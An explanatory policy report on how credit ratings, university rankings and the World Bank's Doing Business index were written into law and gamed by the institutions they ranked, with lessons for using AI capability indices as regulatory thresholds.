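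Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to remove references to credit ratings from its rules and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule* reports that the provision took up 24 lines of an 848-page act. The Federal Reserve had 46 references to remove, according to GlobalCapital's *Fed Needs To Remove 46 Credit-Rating Rule References*.

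The ban soon delayed American adoption of new Basel capital rules, which relied on ratings. The SEC (2014) removed ratings from its financial rules for brokers four years after the act. In June 2023, it was still replacing ratings in another rule with a standard based on credit risk models (Lizarraga, 2023).

Bank regulators replaced ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs with a public formula, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation released a tool for calculating it, according to Financial Services Perspectives' *FDIC Releases New, Simplified Credit-Worthiness Tool*. The formula starts with $K_G$, the capital rate that would apply to the underlying loans, and adjusts it for $W$, the share of loans in serious arrears or default:

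$$K_A=(1-W)\,K_G+0.5\,W$$

It then compares $K_A$ with the losses that lower tranches would absorb. If a pool has a $K_G$ of 8% and its top tranche loses money only after losses exceed 20% of the pool, that tranche gets the minimum risk weight of 20% when no loans are in arrears. When a fifth of the loans are in arrears, $K_A$ rises to 16.4% and the risk weight to about 83%.

Nobody can pay for a better result from this formula, and it accounts for arrears without waiting for a rating agency to correct a mistake. But it treats good and bad loans of the same type alike until borrowers stop paying, so banks still have a reason to choose the riskiest loans of each type.

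Partnoy proposed using credit spreads instead. A credit spread is the extra interest that investors demand on a bond compared with a safe government bond. Spreads react quickly, and no agency sells them. They would have helped less with CDOs, since buyers accepted low interest on AAA tranches. A rule based on spreads might also force banks to sell during a panic.

The reform has only partly worked. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) describes how hard it was to find a replacement everyone would accept. Bradshaw finds in a law review article that regulators still rely heavily on ratings. Private investment guidelines and loan contracts, which section 939A doesn't cover, also often refer to ratings.

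Dodd-Frank also made it easier to sue the agencies. Guo's *Credit Rating Agency Reform* finds that this had little effect on lawsuits, but the threat may have changed the agencies' behaviour. CFA Institute's *Impact of the Dodd–Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) summarises research that found lower ratings and more false warnings after the act, especially in industries where Moody's and S&P had the most reputation to protect. An AI index maker that could be sued over its scores might also become more cautious without becoming more accurate.

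### The EU supervises the agencies instead

The EU kept ratings in its bank rules and put the rating agencies under public supervision. A 2009 regulation requires them to register, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has supervised them directly since 2011. ESMA checks how agencies handle conflicts of interest and whether they follow their own procedures, and it can fine them. In 2021, it fined Moody's €3.7 million over conflicts of interest involving shareholders, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. ESMA may not interfere with the content of a rating or the method behind it. Banks and investors must make their own assessments and not rely mechanically on ratings.

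The EU now applies a similar approach to ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. These ratings resemble AI indices more closely than credit ratings do, because they combine many indicators, no single event proves them right or wrong, and providers often disagree about the same company.

EU Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, requires ESG rating providers to get authorisation from ESMA and disclose their methods. A provider that combines environmental, social and governance ratings into one grade must publish their weights. It must also say whether the grade measures risks to the company or the company's effects on the world. Providers may not sell consulting to companies or investors from the same legal entity, and ESMA can fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover. The EU doesn't prescribe how to calculate the grade.

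Much of this would suit AI index makers. Artificial Analysis already publishes its weights, but similar rules would probably make it separate its advisory work from its rankings, and Arena would have to do the same with any consulting it sells to labs. The credit rating rules also require an agency to publish important changes to its method and allow a month for comments. Such a rule would make it practically impossible to release four new versions of an index in one month, as happened in September 2026. The index would be more stable for the regulator, but it would keep saturated or leaked tests for longer.

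The ESG rules are too new to show whether this kind of supervision improves the grades. They also deal mainly with honesty and openness, and an index can measure the wrong thing even if its producers are honest and open.

### Where AI indices differ

The biggest difference is that a bond eventually either pays or defaults, so outsiders can check a rating agency's record. In 2011 a Senate panel proposed that the SEC rank the agencies by accuracy (Insurance Journal, 2011). But even this check is slow. If an agency expects 1% of 500 companies to default within three years, that is five companies, and seven or eight defaults would hardly show that it was wrong.

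A capability score doesn't predict any event comparable to a default. Ho and colleagues could compare their scale with METR's time horizon, but that is another test of the same models. An index maker could build something closer to a default record by publishing forecasts, such as how well each model will do on tasks that nobody has written yet. Such a record would grow faster than one based on defaults, though it would still provide little information about real-world harm.

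Unlike most bond issuers, AI developers generally don't currently pay to be rated, although some buy other services from index makers. A legal threshold could change this. If a high score gave access to public contracts, developers would have reason to pay for a quick or favourable evaluation, and the index maker would in effect be selling eligibility for those contracts. If a high score instead brought legal duties, developers would prefer whichever approved index scored them lowest. Becker and Milbourn's results suggest that approving more index makers wouldn't solve these problems and might make them worse.

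Using several AI indices could help, depending on who chooses them. Until July 2005, the Lehman bond index classed a bond as junk if either Moody's or S&P did. It then switched to the middle of the ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. When Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was junk, Fitch's rating decided how the bond was classed, so the issuer had a reason to pay for one. A law that used the middle of three AI indices would be less exposed to an error in one of them, but the regulator should name all three in advance.

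A rule tied to an AI index would also change its meaning more suddenly than rules tied to credit ratings did. Corporate ratings inflated gradually, and agencies normally downgrade bonds individually, although in 2007 they had to correct thousands of ratings at once. A new version of an AI index can rescale every model's score on the same day, even when nothing was wrong with the old scores.

### Proposals for AI rating agencies

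Several groups want an AI equivalent of Moody's. IR Impact's *Why companies and investors need AI performance scorings* (2026) compares the AI boom with American railroads, and notes that 36% of US corporate bonds defaulted in the panic of 1873. It credits Moody's ratings with reducing defaults and losses after 1909. That reading is generous, since even Moody's top-rated bonds had a 10% default rate over a period that included the Great Depression.

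Some existing AI ratings measure things other than general capability. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes RiskRubric, which grades the risk of more than 40 models from A to F after testing each with over 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial ones. Trustible, an AI governance company, grades developers' public documentation on 30 criteria and says that credit and ESG ratings inspired its approach. The AIQ Score uses 250 data points to rate companies' management of AI from 0 to 200. According to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, the chairman of the score's administrator said, "Every major asset class eventually gets a quality rating." Credit ratings were useful to investors long before they were written into law, so AI ratings can be useful without legal force.

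ProMarket published a proposal for voluntary ratings modelled on film ratings, which tell parents whether a film is suitable for children. This avoids a single ranking, because a model can suit one group of users and not another. But unlike a film, a model can change after it is rated, because its developer can update it every few weeks.

A proposal in Lawfare would create a benchmarking consortium modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests car insurers fund. Insurers lose money when an unsafe car gets a good grade, so they have a reason to pay for accurate grades. AI insurers could fund AI benchmarks for the same reason, but they would need enough claims to learn which test results predict losses, whereas car insurers have had decades of accident data.

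Another proposal would let governments authorise competing private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get protection from some lawsuits. The certificate would be a regulatory licence in Partnoy's sense, because it would be valuable even if it gave no information about safety. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the lowest standard. These would have to be strong, because developers could choose their certifier, much as banks chose who rated their CDOs.

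## University rankings and the Doing Business index as government criteria

Britain and the Netherlands both have residence permits that depend on private university rankings, and for years governments set targets for their place in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Like AI indices, these rankings are composites of weighted components, and they have no equivalent of the bond default that could prove a credit rating wrong.

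### Visas that depend on a rank

The UK's High Potential Individual visa lets recent graduates of leading foreign universities work in the country without a job offer. The Dutch orientation year gives recent graduates a year to look for work. Both schemes use rankings from Times Higher Education (THE), Quacquarelli Symonds (QS) and ShanghaiRanking. The UK rules below come from the Home Office's *High Potential Individual caseworker guidance* (2026), and the Dutch rules come from the Dutch immigration service IND's *Residence permit for orientation year*.

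| | UK visa | Dutch permit for graduates of foreign universities |
|---|---|---|
| Rank needed | Top 100 overall with two of the three publishers | Top 200, overall or in the graduate's subject, with two of the three publishers |
| Date that counts | Date of the degree | Date of the degree |
| Degree | Bachelor's or higher, from the last five years | Master's or higher, from the last three years |
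| Length of stay | Two years, or three with a doctorate | One year |

Applicants must also meet other conditions, such as language requirements, but a high score on those can't make up for a university's low rank. The Home Office compiles a list of eligible universities each year once all three rankings are out. The Home Secretary can exclude a university from the list but has no power under the rule to add one that narrowly missed.

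The Home Office gives its caseworkers the example of a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon University, awarded on 30 August 2017. Carnegie Mellon wasn't on the list that covered that date, so the application fails. The university appears on the 2018 list in *High Potential Individual visa*, so the same degree awarded in November 2018 would have met the requirement. Refused applicants cannot appeal. They can only ask for an administrative review if they think the caseworker made a mistake.

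Using the date of the degree protects graduates if their university later falls in the rankings. But students choose a university before the relevant list exists. Someone who began a two-year master's in September 2024 and finished in June 2026 depends on the list from November 2025.

Times Higher Education's *‘High potential individual’ visa to expand to more universities* reports criticism that the visa's criteria are arbitrary because small changes in rank can decide who qualifies. In 2023, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Delft joined the list of eligible universities and two American universities dropped off, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s ‘high potential’ visa still ‘too focused on US universities’*.

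The government's choice of cut-off has affected the list much more than these annual movements. The cut-off was originally the top 50, which put 42 universities on the 2024 list, according to Relocate Magazine's *USA dominates new list of global universities*. In November 2025, the Home Office moved it to the top 100 and capped applications at 8,000 a year. By September 2026 the list had 80 universities (*No South Asian universities among UK's 80 HPI visa institutions*, 2026), and the next annual update brought it only to 82 (*No Bangladeshi, other South Asian university makes UK's 2026 HPI list*, 2026).

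The Home Office also expanded the lists for earlier years, according to Chambers' *New expansion of the High Potential Individual HPI visa*, so some people who had graduated up to five years before became eligible, although neither their degree nor their university's rank had changed. The government now plans to extend the visa to the top 150 universities, with a proportional increase in the cap (Electronic Immigration Network, *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*). The cap would presumably rise to about 12,000 applications a year.

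### Why one ranking wasn't enough

Until July 2021, a foreign university needed to be in only one publisher's top 200 for its graduates to qualify for the Dutch permit. The state secretary for justice, Ankie Broekers-Knol, reported in a letter to parliament, *Migratiebeleid* (Tweede Kamer, 2021), that officials had been checking applications against 124 lists. Three were general, 16 covered faculties and 105 covered single subjects. The publishers' lists differed widely.

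Requiring a university to place above the cut-off in two rankings instead of one makes it less likely to qualify by mistake. Suppose a university belongs just below the cut-off, and each of three rankings has a 30% chance of wrongly placing it above. If the errors are independent, the university has a 66% chance of qualifying when it needs one ranking, but only 22% when it needs two. University rankings often use similar data, such as publications and reputation surveys, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the improvement smaller.

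A two-out-of-three rule has the same effect as looking only at the middle rank. It has the same weakness as the Lehman bond index's three-agency rule, because the third publisher decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree.

Dutch officials began the review because of reports that a few dozen people a year were using the permit to enter the country and then immediately claiming asylum, not because the rankings disagreed. Most of these people had degrees from universities on only one publisher's lists, so the stricter rule excluded them. It also excluded everyone else from those universities, including graduates who did want to look for work. The letter doesn't include a figure for how many others were excluded.

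### How law schools changed their behaviour

The Home Office granted only 2,145 High Potential Individual visas in a twelve-month period before the expansion, which is probably too few to influence how universities behave. Rankings affect universities much more through students, donors and reputation, and the best account of this comes from American law schools.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the U.S. News & World Report law school ranking. Their 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity* and 2016 book *Engines of Anxiety* draw on interviews with deans, other administrators and students. The ranking put weight on students' scores on the LSAT admissions test, so schools shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. Some moved applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes, because U.S. News then counted only full-time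 students. Some schools hired their own unemployed graduates for short periods to raise their employment rates.

These tactics differ in how much harm they do. Hiring a graduate for a few months raises the employment rate without improving anyone's long-term prospects. Attracting students with high test scores might make a school better, but it mostly redistributes those students among schools. It also costs money the school could have spent on teaching or on poorer students.

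Espeland and Sauder also describe how a ranking can become self-fulfilling. U.S. News asked academics and lawyers to rate the reputations of schools, including some they knew little about, and the previous year's ranking influenced their answers. A school that fell a few places could then lose applicants and reputation, and so fall further. An AI index has no reputation survey, but a low score could still lower the next one if the score helps decide who gets computing power, as in South Korea's contest.

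### Columbia and the mathematician

U.S. News relied on universities to report much of their own data. Its 2022 edition ranked Columbia University joint second among American universities. In February 2022, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, published an analysis arguing that several of the figures behind this rank were wrong.

Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus counted classes in the university's public directory and estimated the share at between 63% and 67%. Columbia had also reported spending about $3.1 billion a year on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Thaddeus argued that this figure included the cost of treating patients at Columbia's medical centre.

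Columbia later admitted that it had used outdated or incorrect methods for some figures and put the share of small classes at 57%, even lower than Thaddeus's estimate. U.S. News removed the university from the 2022 ranking and placed it 18th in the next one. Nothing suggests that Columbia became much worse in a year, but the drop of 16 places doesn't measure the effect of the errors alone, because Columbia submitted no data for the new edition and U.S. News had to rely on other figures.

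U.S. News had published Columbia's figures without noticing the problem. It took an insider with time and mathematical training, Columbia professor Michael Thaddeus, to find it, and he could do so only because the university's class listings were public. In a more serious case, a former dean of Temple University's business school went to prison for a scheme to submit false data to the magazine.

### QS and its Russian customers

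QS ranks universities and also sells them consulting and other services. In *Does Conflict of Interest Distort Global University Rankings?* (2021), Igor Chirikov, a higher education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, used records of Russian universities' contracts with QS to test whether QS's customers did better in its rankings.

Chirikov used a difference-in-differences design to study the ranks of 28 Russian universities between 2016 and 2021. This means comparing how much frequent customers rose with how much the other universities did, so any initial advantage customers had doesn't bias the result. Frequent customers rose about 0.75 standard deviations, or roughly 140 places, more than the others, and changes in the universities themselves didn't explain the gain. Their scores for staff-to-student ratio, which depend on data from the universities, rose by 0.9 standard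 deviations.

QS rejected the conclusion and said its commercial relationships don't influence its rankings. The study doesn't prove that anyone at QS changed a score for a customer. Universities that bought advice may have been more determined to rise, particularly since the Russian government had a programme to get five universities into the world's top 100. They may also have learned from QS how to present their staff numbers more favourably.

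These explanations matter less to a government that uses the ranking than they would to a court. If advice on reporting can move a university by 140 places, the rank partly measures whether the university bought that advice. The evidence covers only 28 universities in one country, though, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, and the result may not apply elsewhere.

### Governments that set rank targets

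The World Bank's Doing Business project collected data on business regulation from 2003 and ranked countries by how easy they made it to run a company. In its later years the ranking covered 190 economies and gave equal weight to ten topics, such as starting a business, paying taxes and enforcing contracts. The Bank asked local lawyers, accountants and officials how much time and money standard procedures would take for an imaginary company in the country's largest business city.

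Politicians liked having a single number to improve. In 2012, President Putin ordered his government to raise Russia's Doing Business rank from 120th to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted his country to reach the top 50, and it rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used Doing Business data on starting a company as one indicator in choosing which countries could receive its grants.

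Some of the reforms were real. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), the political scientists Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that countries responded to being publicly ranked and chose reforms partly for their effect on the rank. In an experiment, they also found that a country's rank influenced how professional investors saw its opportunities. A finance minister could therefore use the ranking to push through changes that other ministries had blocked, and a simpler company registration procedure is useful even if a country adopts it to improve its rank.

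But a reform could improve a country's rank without doing much for most companies. In India, the World Bank collected data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms elsewhere did not count. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the official procedures with what companies reported in surveys. The times in Doing Business had little relation to the times companies reported, which varied enormously within the same country. Where officials ignored the rules or made private deals, changing the rules raised the score but had less effect on how companies did business.

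### Chile's rank moved when its laws didn't

Chile's place in the Doing Business ranking varied between 25th and 57th from 2006 to 2017. It tended to rise under the conservative president Sebastián Piñera and fall under the socialist Michelle Bachelet. In January 2018, the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that changes in method explained most of the recent decline, and he apologised to Chile.

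Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the scores with a constant method and found that most of Chile's movement disappeared. One of the Bank's changes was to include what happens after a company files its taxes, such as how long it waits for a refund. That is reasonable to measure, but a Chilean voter who saw the country fall would naturally have blamed the government rather than a new component of the index.

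Romer soon clarified that there was no evidence of political motives among the Bank's staff, and an outside audit later that year found no manipulation of Chile's data. An index maker can therefore change a country's rank, and perhaps influence an election campaign, without anyone acting dishonestly. Publishing the old and new methods side by side for a few years would have made the cause of Chile's change in rank obvious.

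### The altered data and the end of the ranking

In 2020, the World Bank found irregularities in the Doing Business data for four countries and paused the ranking. The Bank's board asked the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm published its findings in September 2021.

China was on course to fall from 78th to 85th in the report published in October 2017, while the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital. According to WilmerHale, senior leaders pressed the staff to improve China's result. The staff first considered changing the method, for example by including data from Hong Kong. They then changed some of China's answers on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and China stayed at 78th. WilmerHale said that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, was directly involved. Georgieva denied wrongdoing and remained head of the International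 Monetary Fund after its board reviewed the matter.

Changing a few answers was enough to change a country's rank because each topic counted for a tenth of the total score. Raising the score on one topic by 10 points out of 100 added one point to the country's total, which could move it up several places in the crowded middle of the table.

WilmerHale also found changes that favoured Saudi Arabia in the 2020 report, and said the country's paid advisory projects with the Bank were likely part of the motive. The Bank was ranking governments that owned it and sometimes paid it for advice. Irregularities lowered Azerbaijan's rank, which was published as 34th but should have been 28th.

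The Bank ended Doing Business on the day it released the WilmerHale report. Its replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 with data on 50 economies. It scores each economy separately on its regulations, its public services and how efficiently both work in practice, with no overall ranking. The efficiency scores draw partly on surveys of companies. B-READY also gives credit for rules that protect workers, consumers or the environment, whereas Doing Business mostly treated regulation as a burden.

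The Bank publishes B-READY's detailed data so that outsiders can reproduce the scores, which makes secret changes harder. Its surveys address part of Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's criticism. Dropping the overall rank probably protects less, because anybody can average three scores. It may also weaken the pressure for reform, since a minister would find it harder to campaign on reaching the second-highest group for public services than on reaching the top 50.

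### Self-reported data and tests that outsiders run

Unlike U.S. News, AI index makers can run the tests themselves, as Artificial Analysis does for the whole Intelligence Index, so a developer can't simply submit a false score. The ECI is more exposed to false scores because some of its results come from developers. A developer also can't move its weaker results into a category that isn't counted, as law schools did with part-time students, unless it can choose the effort setting or model version.

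An index maker that runs the tests itself can still alter the results. The Bank collected its own data on China, and its own staff altered them. Outsiders could detect such a change in an AI index by repeating the test, but someone like Thaddeus couldn't do this if the questions were private. A regulator could appoint an auditor who may see the private questions and rerun a sample of the tests.

### Weights and ranks near a cut-off

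In 2023, QS added new components to its ranking, including sustainability and international research partnerships, and reduced the weights of several old ones. KAIST, a leading South Korean university, fell from 42nd to 56th. If the UK visa, which had a top-50 cut-off at the time, had depended on QS alone, the new formula could have made that year's KAIST graduates ineligible. Chile had the same problem, and a legal threshold of 50 on the Intelligence Index would too, except that university rankings come out once a year.

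A top-ten cut-off, unlike one based on scores, still selects the same models if harder tests lower every model's score by a fifth. But a model's rank also depends on its competitors. Suppose a law imposed safety duties on the developers of the ten highest-ranked models. A developer would escape those duties as soon as enough rivals released better models, even though its own model was as dangerous as before. This is a minor nuisance in a visa rule based on university rankings, because universities change slowly. AI rankings could change this much within weeks, and one company could push everyone else off the list by releasing several versions of its best model.

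The two-out-of-three rule would be easier to copy, but it requires three indices that cover the same models, and CAISI, for example, has tested only some models. The indices would also have to be reasonably independent, because if all three included the same public benchmarks, any contamination of those benchmarks would affect all three.

### Pressure from the ranked

Those being ranked can also try to change the ranking. In November 2022, Yale and Harvard announced that their law schools would stop cooperating with U.S. News, and many others followed. The magazine kept ranking them, but it switched to data that the schools had to publish anyway and gave more weight to graduates' employment and bar exam results. The pressure probably improved the ranking, as it may have done when South Korea asked Stanford to recount the country's notable models. The law schools objected publicly, whereas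 the World Bank's own leaders applied pressure over China's Doing Business rank in private.

U.S. News could keep ranking law schools without their cooperation because the American Bar Association required them to publish the data. An AI index maker can buy access to any model that is on sale, but it depends on the developer for access to an unreleased one. A few companies make nearly all the top-ranked models, so losing the cooperation of one of them would hurt an AI index more than losing a single law school hurt U.S. News. Developers would have less leverage over an index if the law required them to give approved testers access before release, or if every request to change a score or a method were logged publicly.
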